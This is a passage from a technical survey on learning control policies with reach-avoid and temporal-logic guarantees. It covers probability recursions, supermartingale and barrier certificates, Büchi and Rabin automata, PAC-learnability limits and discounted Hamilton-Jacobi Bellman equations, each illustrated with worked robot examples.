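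The true probability is the least solution, 8/9. A robot that goes back to the ramp whenever it slips will eventually reach either the dock or the ditch, and the dock is eight times as likely. Repeating the recursion from V₀ gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.86 and so on for the yard. These numbers rise towards 8/9 and can't pass it, because each one includes only deliveries within a fixed number of steps. If the calculation starts from 1 in the yard, it stays at 1. That largest solution is the highest probability of satisfying the weak until, which a robot can satisfy by waiting forever.

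Even with the correct values, a program that picks any action with the highest value may wait forever and never deliver the parcel, because waiting and driving to the ramp both have value 8/9.

As with the margin score, a discount factor makes the solution unique. Here it also breaks the tie, because waiting lowers the discounted value. For a system with a fixed policy, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) uses a value function that counts a safe arrival after τ steps as γ^τ instead of 1. This value tends to the true probability as γ approaches 1. In the robot example, the best discounted value in the yard is 0.705 for γ = 0.9, 0.869 for γ = 0.99 and 0.887 for γ = 0.999.

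### Average margins

Maximising the average margin score can favour a policy that usually fails. Suppose one policy earns a margin of +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, while another always earns +0.5. The first has the higher average, 1.2, although it fails four times in five and the second never fails. A rare, large success can outweigh many narrow failures in the average, but not in the probability of success, which depends only on the sign of each margin.

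Another tempting step is to put an expectation into the max–min recursion for margins:

V(x) = min { q(x), max { r(x), max over u of expected V(next state) } }.

This recursion computes neither the probability of success nor the average margin score. Suppose a system has r = −1 and one move left, which leads to r = 10 with probability 0.2 or r = −3 with probability 0.8, and q is 20 throughout. The margin score counts the best moment of the trajectory, so it is 10 in the first case and −1 in the second. Its average is again 1.2, and the probability of success is 0.2. The recursion first takes the weighted average of 10 and −3, which is −0.4, and then the larger of −0.4 and −1, so it returns −0.4.

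The difference arises because the margin score uses the best moment after the random outcome is known, while the recursion compares the present margin with an average over outcomes. In this example, −0.4 is the best average for someone who must decide now whether to accept −1 or move on. To compute the average margin score correctly, a program has to add the best score so far and the worst safety margin so far to the state.

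The three quantities are equal if r and q take only the values 0 and 1, with r = 1 in the target and q = 0 in the unsafe set. The max–min recursion then reduces to the recursion for probabilities.

### Computing the probability

The recursion is easy to apply to four states, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a finite Markov decision process. Some of these methods have a proven error bound, but they are as limited in dimension as the Hamilton–Jacobi grids.

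Linear programming replaces the maximum in the recursion with one inequality for each action. With two steps left, the linear program for the robot example is to minimise V(yard) + V(ramp) subject to V(yard) ≥ 0.6 for the shortcut, V(yard) ≥ 0.8 for driving to the ramp, and V(ramp) ≥ 0.86. The solution is V(yard) = 0.8 and V(ramp) = 0.86, as in the table. Any values that satisfy the inequalities are upper bounds on the true values, and minimising lowers these bounds to the true values. Without a time limit, the minimisation also selects the least solution.

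In a continuous space, this programme has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities. Kariotoglou and colleagues make the number of unknowns finite by writing V as a weighted sum of a fixed number of bell-shaped functions, which still gives an upper bound. They then keep only a random sample of the inequalities. Some of the omitted inequalities may not hold, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. An upper bound of 0.95 doesn't show that a policy is safe, because the true chance of success could be far lower.

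Haesaert and colleagues use *fitted value iteration*, which works backwards through the time steps. At each step, the program

1. picks random safe states outside the target,
2. simulates several next states for every action from each of them,
3. averages the values of those next states and keeps the highest average, and
4. fits a function to the results.

The guarantee takes the form "the error exceeds Δ with probability at most δ". Haesaert and colleagues find that their bounds are generally tighter than grid bounds. Unlike grid bounds, which hold with certainty, theirs have a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set.

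### Proving a lower bound

A *certificate* is a function that proves a lower bound on the probability of success without computing it. The idea is familiar from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. The chance of ever holding £5 is at most one in five, since otherwise the gambler could stop at £5 and have more than £1 on average. The gambler's money is a *supermartingale*, a process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

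*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a certificate called a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. Here V measures danger, so low values are good. The table gives the four conditions and shows that they hold for the robot that always uses the ramp. In this example, p = 0.8 and V is 1 in the yard, 0.8 at the ramp, 0 at the dock and 6 in the ditch.

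| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| V is never negative | The lowest value is 0 |
| V ≤ 1 at every starting state | The yard has V = 1 |
| V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe set | The ditch has V = 6, and 1/(1 − p) is 5 |
| Outside the target, wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p), V falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step | From 1 to 0.8 in the yard, and from 0.8 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.7 at the ramp, so ε = 0.1 |

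As with the gambler, V starts at 1 and has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 5, so the robot falls into the ditch with probability at most 0.2. It can't stay between the yard and the ramp forever, because V would fall by 0.1 per step on average and eventually become negative. The robot therefore reaches the dock with probability at least 0.8. The true probability is 8/9, so the bound is not tight.

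Žikelić and colleagues trained one neural network as the policy and another as V. A verifier checks the conditions at closely spaced points and uses a limit on how fast the functions can change to cover the gaps. Wherever a condition fails, the program adds that point to the training data and tries again. They tested the method on three control tasks. Its guarantee has no time limit, but it needs a model of the system and the noise, and checking closely spaced points brings back the computational burden of a grid. It also can't prove success with probability one when there is an unsafe set, since 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

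Other certificates use a function v that measures success instead of danger. It must be at most 1 in the target, at most 0 in the unsafe set, and no higher than its expected next value everywhere else. The value of v at the start is then a lower bound on the probability of success, provided that the system can't stay outside both sets forever. Without this proviso, the bound can fail. For the robot that waits in the yard, setting v(yard) = 1 meets all three conditions on v, but the robot never reaches the dock.

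*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five sets of conditions for such *barrier* functions. Each set rules out the possibility that the system stays safe forever without reaching the target, but has a drawback.

| Certificate | How it rules out waiting | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One function for safety, another for progress | The progress function falls by at least ε per step | It also requires a chance of staying safe forever |
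| Reach-avoid supermartingale (two versions) | V falls by at least ε, or by a fixed percentage | It needs a region that the system never leaves, whatever the noise |
| Discounted function | v ≤ γ · expected v(next state) | Someone has to choose γ |
| Functions v and w | v ≤ expected w(next state) − w, with w bounded | It needs a second function |

In the last row, w has to rise by at least v on average at every step. A bounded function can't rise indefinitely, so v can't stay positive while the system waits. When the robot waits in the yard, w never changes, so v(yard) is at most 0.

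The drawback in the first row is serious for reach-avoid problems because it rules out cases like the loading bay's belt, where the robot succeeds but can't stay safe forever. Cao and colleagues had the same problem in one of their examples, where the search for this kind of certificate failed even at a threshold of 0.15. Their searches over polynomials did better than their neural-network searches, which failed in two of the three examples, although the networks were small and had only ten rounds of correction.

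### When a certificate must exist

If a search for a certificate fails, the policy may be unsafe, or it may be safe but unable to meet the certificate's conditions. Earlier work had proved that a discounted certificate always exists for a single starting state whose probability of success is strictly above the threshold. That did not settle whether one exists for a whole region of starting states, because each state might need a different γ, and these could come arbitrarily close to 1.

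In August 2026, Xue and Ong proved that a single γ below 1 is enough for the whole region. Their proof assumes that the region is closed and bounded, that the safe and target sets are open, and that the next state depends continuously on the current one. It also assumes that every starting state has a probability of success strictly above the threshold. Under these assumptions, a γ that works at one state also works at all states close to it. Because the region is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, so the largest of their γs works everywhere.

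They tested the conditions on a two-dimensional system where simulations put the lowest probability of success at 0.8445. With polynomials of degree 20 and γ = 0.999, they proved a bound of 0.83. With γ = 0.9, they couldn't prove even 0.70 at any degree. A single step in this system moves the state by less than 0.12, and the target is at least 0.78 away, so reaching it takes at least seven steps. This means no certificate with γ = 0.9 can prove more than 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The version with v and w doesn't require choosing γ, and it also proved a bound of 0.83 at degree 20.

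The function in Xue and Ong's proof may have jumps, which polynomials approximate badly. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, September 2026) proved that a polynomial certificate exists if the noise is spread out enough, meaning that very small sets of next states always have very small probability. For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for a certificate by writing the required inequalities in terms of sums of squares, which are never negative. Xue also proved that this search succeeds once the polynomials' degree is high enough.

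The condition on the noise excludes some ordinary systems. In Xue and Ong's example, the noise affects only one of the two coordinates, so the next state falls with probability one on a line, which has zero area. Vehicle models often have the same feature, because a gust changes the speed first and the position only later. The search can still succeed, as it did in that example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success.

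### Value functions as certificates

RL programs already estimate value functions, and Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that some of these are certificates in disguise. Suppose a policy reaches a target with certainty and then stays there, and the reward is 1 for each step in the target and 0 elsewhere. Outside the target, the Bellman equation for this policy is

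V(x) = γ · expected V(next state),

so V rises on average as the system approaches the target. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), and W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is therefore never negative and falls on average. If the expected time to reach the target has an upper limit, W falls by at least a fixed amount per step. Abate and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL formula, using rewards that depend on an automaton for the formula. One of their two reward designs requires knowing which sets of states the policy never leaves. The other needs only the formula, but it applies the discount only in states with a non-zero reward.

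They tested the result on a 20 × 20 grid where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight formulas, they computed the exact value functions of two policies, one that satisfies the formula with certainty and one that doesn't. All the satisfying policies produced valid certificates and none of the others did. For "reach b and never enter a hole", the second policy succeeded with probability about 0.45.

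These certificates cover only success with probability one, so the robot on the ramp, which succeeds eight times in nine, can't have one. Abate and colleagues also leave open what happens when a program learns V from samples. Anyone with a model of the system can check the conditions on the learned V, and if they hold, the proof is valid however inaccurate V is. But with γ = 0.99, the expected next value is only about 1% higher than the present one, so an error of just over 1% in the wrong direction can make a correct policy fail the check.

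## Temporal logic enters reinforcement learning, 2014 to 2021

For a single reach-avoid objective with no time limit, a robot can choose its next move based only on its current cell. With longer formulas, the best move can also depend on the past. If the task is to visit column 2 and then A1, a robot on A1 has finished if it has already visited column 2. Otherwise, it has to go there and come back. RL programs usually pick actions based on the current state, so researchers add the relevant part of the past to the state.

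### A formula as an automaton

An *automaton* is a machine with finitely many states of its own. At each step it changes state according to which propositions are true. The automaton for ¬a U g ("no oil until the target") has three states and starts in Waiting.

| Automaton state | Robot in oil | Robot at target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting** | go to Failed | go to Done | stay |
| **Done** | stay | stay | stay |
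| **Failed** | stay | stay | stay |

On the ride through the loading bay, the automaton stays in Waiting at A1, A2, B2 and B3 and moves to Done at B4. The oil at B5 makes no difference, because no transition leads out of Done. If a robot instead starts at A5 and drives through A4 to B4, the automaton moves to Failed at A4, and reaching the target no longer helps.

The *product* combines the two machines. Its states are pairs such as (A1, Waiting), so the product of the loading bay and this automaton has 10 × 3 = 30 states. A policy on the product can choose different actions in the same cell, depending on how much of the task the robot has completed. A program doesn't have to build the product in advance. It can run the environment and the automaton side by side and pair their current states, as *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi,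 2023) points out.

Some tasks, such as GF g ("keep returning to the target forever"), have no final state like Done. A *Büchi automaton* for such a task marks certain transitions as accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The same rule works for ¬a U g if the loop at Done is the accepting transition.

A *deterministic* Büchi automaton, in which the current state and the propositions fix the next state, cannot express reach-and-stay, FG g. It would have to take an accepting transition after a long enough stay in the target, since the stay might be permanent. A robot that repeatedly stayed that long and then left would therefore produce infinitely many accepting transitions, and the automaton would accept its behavior even though it never stayed in the target permanently.

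One remedy is a *Rabin automaton*, which has pairs of sets, one "bad" and one "good". A trajectory satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the bad set only finitely often and the good set infinitely often. FG g needs only one pair, in which every step outside the target counts as bad and every step inside it counts as good.

The other remedy is to let the agent announce that its final stay has begun. After the announcement, every step in the target is accepting and any step outside it means failure. A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* allows such choices only before its accepting part, and the product treats each choice as an extra action. An agent that announces too early fails that attempt, but it can wait longer in the next one. Some other automata with choices are unsuitable because the right choice depends on future events. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient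 Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses limit-deterministic automata.

### Accepting end components

Suppose the robot that had to get from the yard to the dock must now travel back and forth between the dock and a charger forever, which is written GF dock ∧ GF charger. The road between the two is safe, but a robot that falls into the ditch can't get out. The automaton records which place the robot must visit next and takes an accepting transition whenever the robot completes a round trip.

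Once the robot reaches the dock, it can keep making round trips with certainty. The product states it passes through form an *end component*, which is a set of states together with some of the actions available in each. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can take the system from any state in it to any other. An end component is *accepting* if it contains an accepting transition.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, take two facts about end components from a 1998 thesis by Luca de Alfaro. Inside an end component, some policy stays there forever and visits every state and action with probability one. And whatever the policy, the system ends up in some end component with probability one. A trajectory can therefore satisfy the formula only by settling in an accepting end component, and once it has reached one, the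 rest of the task can succeed with certainty. This gives

best probability of satisfying the formula = best probability of reaching an accepting end component.

For the robot in the yard, both sides equal 8/9, its highest probability of reaching the dock. The unsafe set needs no separate treatment, because the automaton can't take an accepting transition after it enters Failed. Specialists in *model checking*, the use of computers to test models of systems against formulas, can solve any LTL task this way if the model is known and finite.

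To find the end components, however, a program needs the *transition graph*, which shows the transitions that have a probability above zero. Suppose each trip along the road had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the ditch. A robot that made trips forever would eventually fall in, so the dock and charger would no longer form an end component, and the best probability of success would drop from 8/9 to 0. A program that had estimated every transition probability to within one in ten thousand could not distinguish this road from one with no risk of ending in the ditch.

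### Rewards instead of a graph

An RL agent usually starts without the transition graph needed to find end components. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) replaced that search with rewards on the product of the MDP and a Rabin automaton. For each Rabin pair, they gave a positive reward in the good set and a negative reward in the bad set. If there are several pairs, the algorithm runs once for each and then checks the resulting policies. Their theorem stated that if some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, then for at least one pair, a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty would produce such a policy.

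Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample on a 2 × 2 grid. A robot starts in one corner, with a trap in the opposite corner and a charging station in each of the other two. It can rest or go, and going moves it along its row or its column at random. Its task is to settle at either station and never enter the trap. Going once and then resting always works. But each station has its own Rabin pair, and the rewards for one pair make the robot leave the other station to try again. If both directions are equally likely, it lands in the trap half the times it leaves, and its overall chance of success is only 2/3. The rewards for the second pair cause the same mistake at the first station.

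A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has no Rabin pairs to choose between. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening introduced the first reward based on this kind of automaton in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018), according to Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The learner gets a fixed positive reward in accepting states and zero elsewhere. This reward can still produce the wrong policy, because discounting can favour reaching accepting states quickly over reaching them reliably.

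The problem arises even for the formula F g with a reward of 1 for reaching g. Suppose a robot can choose between a one-step route that succeeds 90% of the time and a 20-step route that always succeeds.

| γ | One step, 90% success | 20 steps, certain success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899 | 0.999²⁰ = 0.980 |

At γ = 0.99 the robot takes the risky route, and at γ = 0.999 it takes the safe one. But if the safe route took 107 steps, the robot would take the risky one again at γ = 0.999. For any γ below 1, the robot rejects the safe route if it is long enough. Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no choice of rewards avoids this. They describe an environment with four states where, for any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history,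 some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest reward differ from the one most likely to reach the target.

The length of the route stops mattering if the program maximises the long-run average reward and gets 1 for every step after arrival. Alur and colleagues show that this works for both "eventually" and "always". It fails for GF g, because an average measures how often the system visits the target, while the formula only requires that the visits never stop. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps. The second makes one at every step with probability 1/2, and otherwise never makes any. The second has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.1, but only the first is certain to satisfy the formula.

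### Turning acceptance into arrival

Hahn and colleagues solved the frequency problem by changing the environment as well as the reward. Their construction has one parameter, ζ, which is between 0 and 1 and usually close to 1.

1. Form the product of the environment and a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. Add a new state t, the *sink*, which the system can never leave.
3. At every accepting transition, send the system to t with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of its ordinary destinations by ζ.
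4. Look for the policy with the highest probability of reaching t.

A simulator can do this without knowing any transition probabilities. It only has to toss a biased coin after each accepting transition.

With ζ = 0.99, a robot that travels between the dock and the charger has a 1% chance of going to the sink t on each round trip. Its chance of avoiding the sink for k round trips is 0.99ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows, so a robot that never stops travelling reaches the sink with probability one, however many steps a round trip takes. A robot in the ditch makes no accepting transitions and never reaches the sink. The best chance of reaching the sink from the yard is therefore 8/9, the same as the best chance of satisfying the formula.

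The two probabilities can differ if a trajectory makes some accepting transitions and then fails. Suppose one shuttle makes ten round trips and then breaks down permanently, while another runs forever but starts only 60% of the time. The first never satisfies the formula, but with ζ = 0.9 it reaches the sink with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 and looks better than the second. With ζ = 0.99, the first shuttle's chance falls to 0.10, and the second looks better.

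More generally, let P be a policy's probability of satisfying the Büchi condition on the product, and let f be the expected number of accepting transitions it makes before the system settles in its final group of states. Then

P ≤ probability of reaching t ≤ P + (1 − ζ) · f.

The upper bound holds because each of these early transitions adds at most 1 − ζ to the probability of reaching the sink t. On a finite product, it is enough to compare policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. Among them, the highest probability of satisfying the formula exceeds the next highest by some gap. Once (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than that gap for every policy, the policy most likely to reach t is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, any ζ works, because only such policies reach t with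 probability one.

Hahn and colleagues tested the construction on 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. A model checker with full access to each model confirmed the probabilities that the RL program had learned. In one model, the program had to choose between a long chain of accepting transitions that ended in failure and a chain with no accepting transitions that ended in success. It found the right chain only when ζ was close to 1. With small values, it estimated both chains at about 1 and chose between them at random, although any ζ should work here in theory.

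Setting ζ close to 1 delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, the system makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink and collects its reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues note that training therefore needs long episodes, and propose a modified reward that arrives earlier.

Bozkurt and colleagues raise another objection, about *Q-learning*, a common RL method that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. Without a discount factor, Q-learning can get stuck at estimates that are too high, as the recursion did for the robot waiting in the yard. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use two discount factors and no sink. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. Everywhere else, the reward is zero and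 the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that a policy's value tends to its probability of satisfying the formula as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to zero.

The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these settings, a policy that makes an accepting visit every ten steps has a value of 0.991, while a policy that makes one at every step in half of its runs, and none in the rest, has a value of 0.5. If γ were also 0.99, the first policy's value would fall to 0.105 and the second would wrongly rank higher. In one test, a robot had to settle in a safe cell of a 20-cell grid, and the shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot took a longer route that avoided the risk.

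In another test, a robot in a nursery had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to alert an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this formula had 47 states, so combining it with the 20 cells gave a product with 940 states. Some later agents work through an automaton one subgoal at a time, which keeps each learning problem smaller.

Each method is correct only when its parameter, ζ in one and γ in the other, is above a threshold. Alur and colleagues point out that these thresholds depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. In practice, users pick a value close to 1 without knowing whether it is high enough.

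### What a bounded number of samples can't settle

RL theorists often ask for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The user picks an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. After a limited number of samples, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

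Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if it is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Reach the target within 100 steps without touching oil" is finitary. The ordinary reach-avoid objective ¬a U g and plain F g are not.

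Their proof for "eventually" can be pictured as a robot in a room with two buttons. Each press of one button opens a door to the target with probability p, each press of the other opens a trapdoor with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The best policy is to keep pressing the door button, which succeeds with certainty, but the robot can't tell which button that is until something opens, because until then the data look the same in both arrangements of the buttons. Switching between buttons doesn't help, because any policy's chances of success in the two arrangements add up to 1.

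The chance that nothing opens in N presses is (1 − p)^N, and in that case the program can do no better than guess. To keep the chance of returning a bad policy below δ, it needs

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The room has the same number of states and actions each time, so no limit based on those numbers can be high enough for every p.

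Yang and colleagues extend the proof to all other formulas that are not finitary. Each has a trajectory that satisfies the formula if its pattern repeats forever but can still turn into a failure after any number of repetitions, or one that fails if its pattern repeats forever but can still turn into a success. With suitable labels on the states, learning the formula becomes as hard as finding the right button. Better exploration would not remove the difficulty, since the proof also covers programs that can sample any action in any state at any time.

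They also ran the algorithms of Sadigh and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues on two environments, including the two-button environment. In each case, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy rose steeply as the environment's rare transitions became less likely.

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result for "always" at about the same time. Suppose a robot has to stay in a room forever and can wait in two ways, one that is safe and one that has a tiny chance of moving it out of the room at each step. The first succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, however small that chance is. With discounted rewards, by contrast, small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the value.

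That is also why a program can learn with discounted rewards in the room with two buttons. With p at one in a million, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the target, the right button has a discounted value of about 0.0001 and the wrong one has a value of 0. For any ε above 0.0001, a program that presses the wrong button forever is within ε of optimal by the discounted measure, although it never reaches the target.

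### Guarantees with extra knowledge

Despite the impossibility results, guarantees are possible when the user knows something about the transitions. Perez and colleagues cite an algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) that requires the transition graph, and one by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that uses the smallest non-zero transition probability. Either piece of information would help with the two buttons, because the graph shows which button can open the door, and a lower limit on p determines how many presses the program needs.

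Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the *ε-recurrence time* T. Under any policy, the system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that group. For a given policy, T is the number of steps the system needs to visit every state in such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For a whole environment, T is the largest of these numbers over all policies that depend only on the current state. A trajectory of that length usually shows what the system will keep doing forever. With the two buttons and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 steps if p is 0.001 and about 3 million if p is one in a million.

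Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state of the product. An action is unfamiliar in a state until it has been tried there k times. The algorithm treats unfamiliar actions as if they led straight to success, so the policy that looks best keeps trying them. It follows that policy for T steps, updates its estimates and computes a new policy. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach an unfamiliar action within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps spent on policies more than 9ε from the best grows at most as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

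These bounds are very loose in practice. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the robot had to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state, and even then the policy's probability of success could be 0.3 below the best possible. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, which suggests that far fewer trials would be enough.

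The user also has to know T, for which Perez and colleagues give an upper limit based on the smallest non-zero transition probability. In this grid, where that probability is 0.2, the limit is about 20 billion steps, while the actual value of T is 19.

Another approach is to change the objective. Yang and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the substitutes used by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues are learnable for any fixed ζ or γ below 1. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition under which an objective is learnable. Roughly, a program must be able to approximate a trajectory's score as closely as required from a long enough initial part of it. Discounted rewards meet this condition because late rewards barely affect the score. The formula F g doesn't, because a trajectory that hasn't reached the target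 after a million steps may still score either 0 or 1. But a guarantee for the substitute implies little about the original formula unless ζ or γ is beyond its unknown threshold.

Hahn and colleagues' construction turns every LTL formula into "eventually t", a reach-avoid objective with nothing to avoid. The two-button example, on which every algorithm fails, also has an "eventually" objective. Reducing LTL to reach-avoid therefore simplifies the task but doesn't remove this difficulty, which comes from rare transitions in the environment. The same applies to discounted max–min Bellman equations, which an agent can solve from samples but which give less weight to distant events.

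## A Bellman equation that can be learned, from 2018

The max–min equation for the loading bay was

V(x) = min { q(x), max { r(x), max over u of V(next state) } }.

A program can solve the equation by *value iteration*. It starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side at every state, and repeats with the results as its next guess. If the first guess is min{r, q}, the score for stopping at once, then n rounds give the best score achievable within n steps, and the guesses rise to the true value.

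Other first guesses can lead to a wrong answer, as happened with the recursion for probabilities when the robot waited in the yard. Suppose a robot is locked in a room and the target is outside, so r = −1 and q = 1 in every cell it can reach. The true value is −1, but a first guess of V = 1 everywhere gives min{1, max{−1, 1}} = 1 in every round. Every constant from −1 to 1 solves the equation.

On a grid, the programmer can choose the right first guess for V. An RL agent usually stores V in a neural network, whose initial values are more or less arbitrary. Errors during training can also push V too high, and the equation does not bring an overestimate back down.

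The remedy is to make the update a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by a fixed factor below 1. The equation then has only one solution, and value iteration approaches it from any starting point.

### Discounting the avoid problem

The first fix covered only *avoid* problems, where the system must stay out of the unsafe set forever and the score is the lowest margin q along the trajectory. Because the score is a minimum, multiplying the margin at step t by γᵗ to make later margins matter less can have the opposite effect. Suppose the margin is 3 now and 5 in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later margin shrinks to 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.74, so the later moment is scored as more dangerous even though it is safer.

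Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, avoid this by first subtracting a number L that q never exceeds:

score = L + min over t of γᵗ (q(x_t) − L).

Every term in the minimum is now zero or negative, so discounting moves it up towards zero and later dangers count for less. In discrete time, the Bellman equation becomes

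V(x) = min { q(x), (1 − γ)L + γ · max over u of V(next state) }.

Akametalu and colleagues mainly wanted faster grid calculations. With a contraction, a program can start from the solution for a similar system, which saves time if that solution is a good initial guess. They also pointed out that RL methods could now learn reachable sets for systems with unknown dynamics.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, followed this up with an equation that doesn't need L:

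V(x) = (1 − γ) q(x) + γ · min { q(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

According to Ganai and colleagues, this is a tighter contraction, so learning can converge faster, although the two equations are the same when the margin takes only two values. The 2019 experiments compared Q-learning's results with analytic and numerical solutions, then moved on to a simulated running robot with 18 state dimensions, far more than a grid can handle. Papers still often start from this equation, including *λ-Reachability* (2026), on safety for humanoid robots, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

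### Adding a target

Hsu and colleagues extended this approach to reach-avoid problems in 2021. With the signs turned round, their equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) min { r(x), q(x) } + γ · min { q(x), max { r(x), max over u of V(next state) } }.

The paper interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step. If the episode ends, which happens with probability 1 − γ, the score is min{r, q}, because the system has to be both in the target and safe at that moment. If it continues, the undiscounted equation applies.

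This reading is useful, but the equation doesn't compute the average score of episodes that end at random. Suppose q is high throughout, and r is 0 now, −1 at the next step and 2 from then on. With γ = 0.9, the best margin reached before the episode ends averages 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. The equation gives 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7 at the second state and 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53 at the first. The results differ because the equation averages before it takes the maximum, as the max–min recursion does with random outcomes.

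To prove that the update is a contraction, let V and W be two guesses, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state.

1. The best next values under V and W differ by at most D, because raising every value by D would raise the maximum by exactly D.
2. Taking the larger of each with r, and then the smaller of each with q, can't increase the difference, because r and q are the same for both guesses.
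3. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γD. The term (1 − γ) min{r, q} is the same for both guesses and cancels.

After n updates, the two guesses differ by at most γⁿD. In the locked room, a first guess of 1 becomes 2γⁿ − 1 after n updates, which tends to the true value, −1. With γ = 0.9, the guess becomes negative at the seventh update.

Q-learning can compute the right-hand side without a model of the system, using the margins observed on each move and the current estimate for the next state. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for a finite system without randomness, this form of Q-learning converges with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof doesn't cover Q-learning with neural networks.

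### Cautious about arriving, over-confident about staying safe

Discounting changes the value function, and for some states it changes the sign. Consider a safe corridor with a target at one end, where r is 1 at the target and −1 elsewhere, and q is 1 throughout. At the target, V = 1. At a distance of k cells, the robot's best move is towards the target, so

V_k = −(1 − γ) + γV_{k−1}, which gives V_k = 2γᵏ − 1.

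The true value is 1 in every cell, but V_k falls below zero when γᵏ is less than a half. With γ = 0.9, V_k is 0.06 six cells from the target and −0.04 at seven cells, so its sign correctly indicates success only up to six cells away.

Now suppose the robot in the corridor is certain to crash, with q = −1 at the crash and 1 elsewhere, and the task is only to avoid crashing. If V_k is the value k cells from the crash, the 2019 equation gives V_k = (1 − γ) + γV_{k−1}, starting from V₀ = −1, so V_k = 1 − 2γᵏ. The equation of Akametalu and colleagues gives the same values if L = 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot seven or more cells from the crash counts as safe, even though it cannot avoid crashing. Likewise, a car that will hit a wall in 15 steps whatever the driver does has a value of 0.59.

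| γ | Farthest cell from which the equation recognises a safe arrival | Nearest doomed cell that counts as safe | Rounds until any two guesses between −1 and 1 agree to within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
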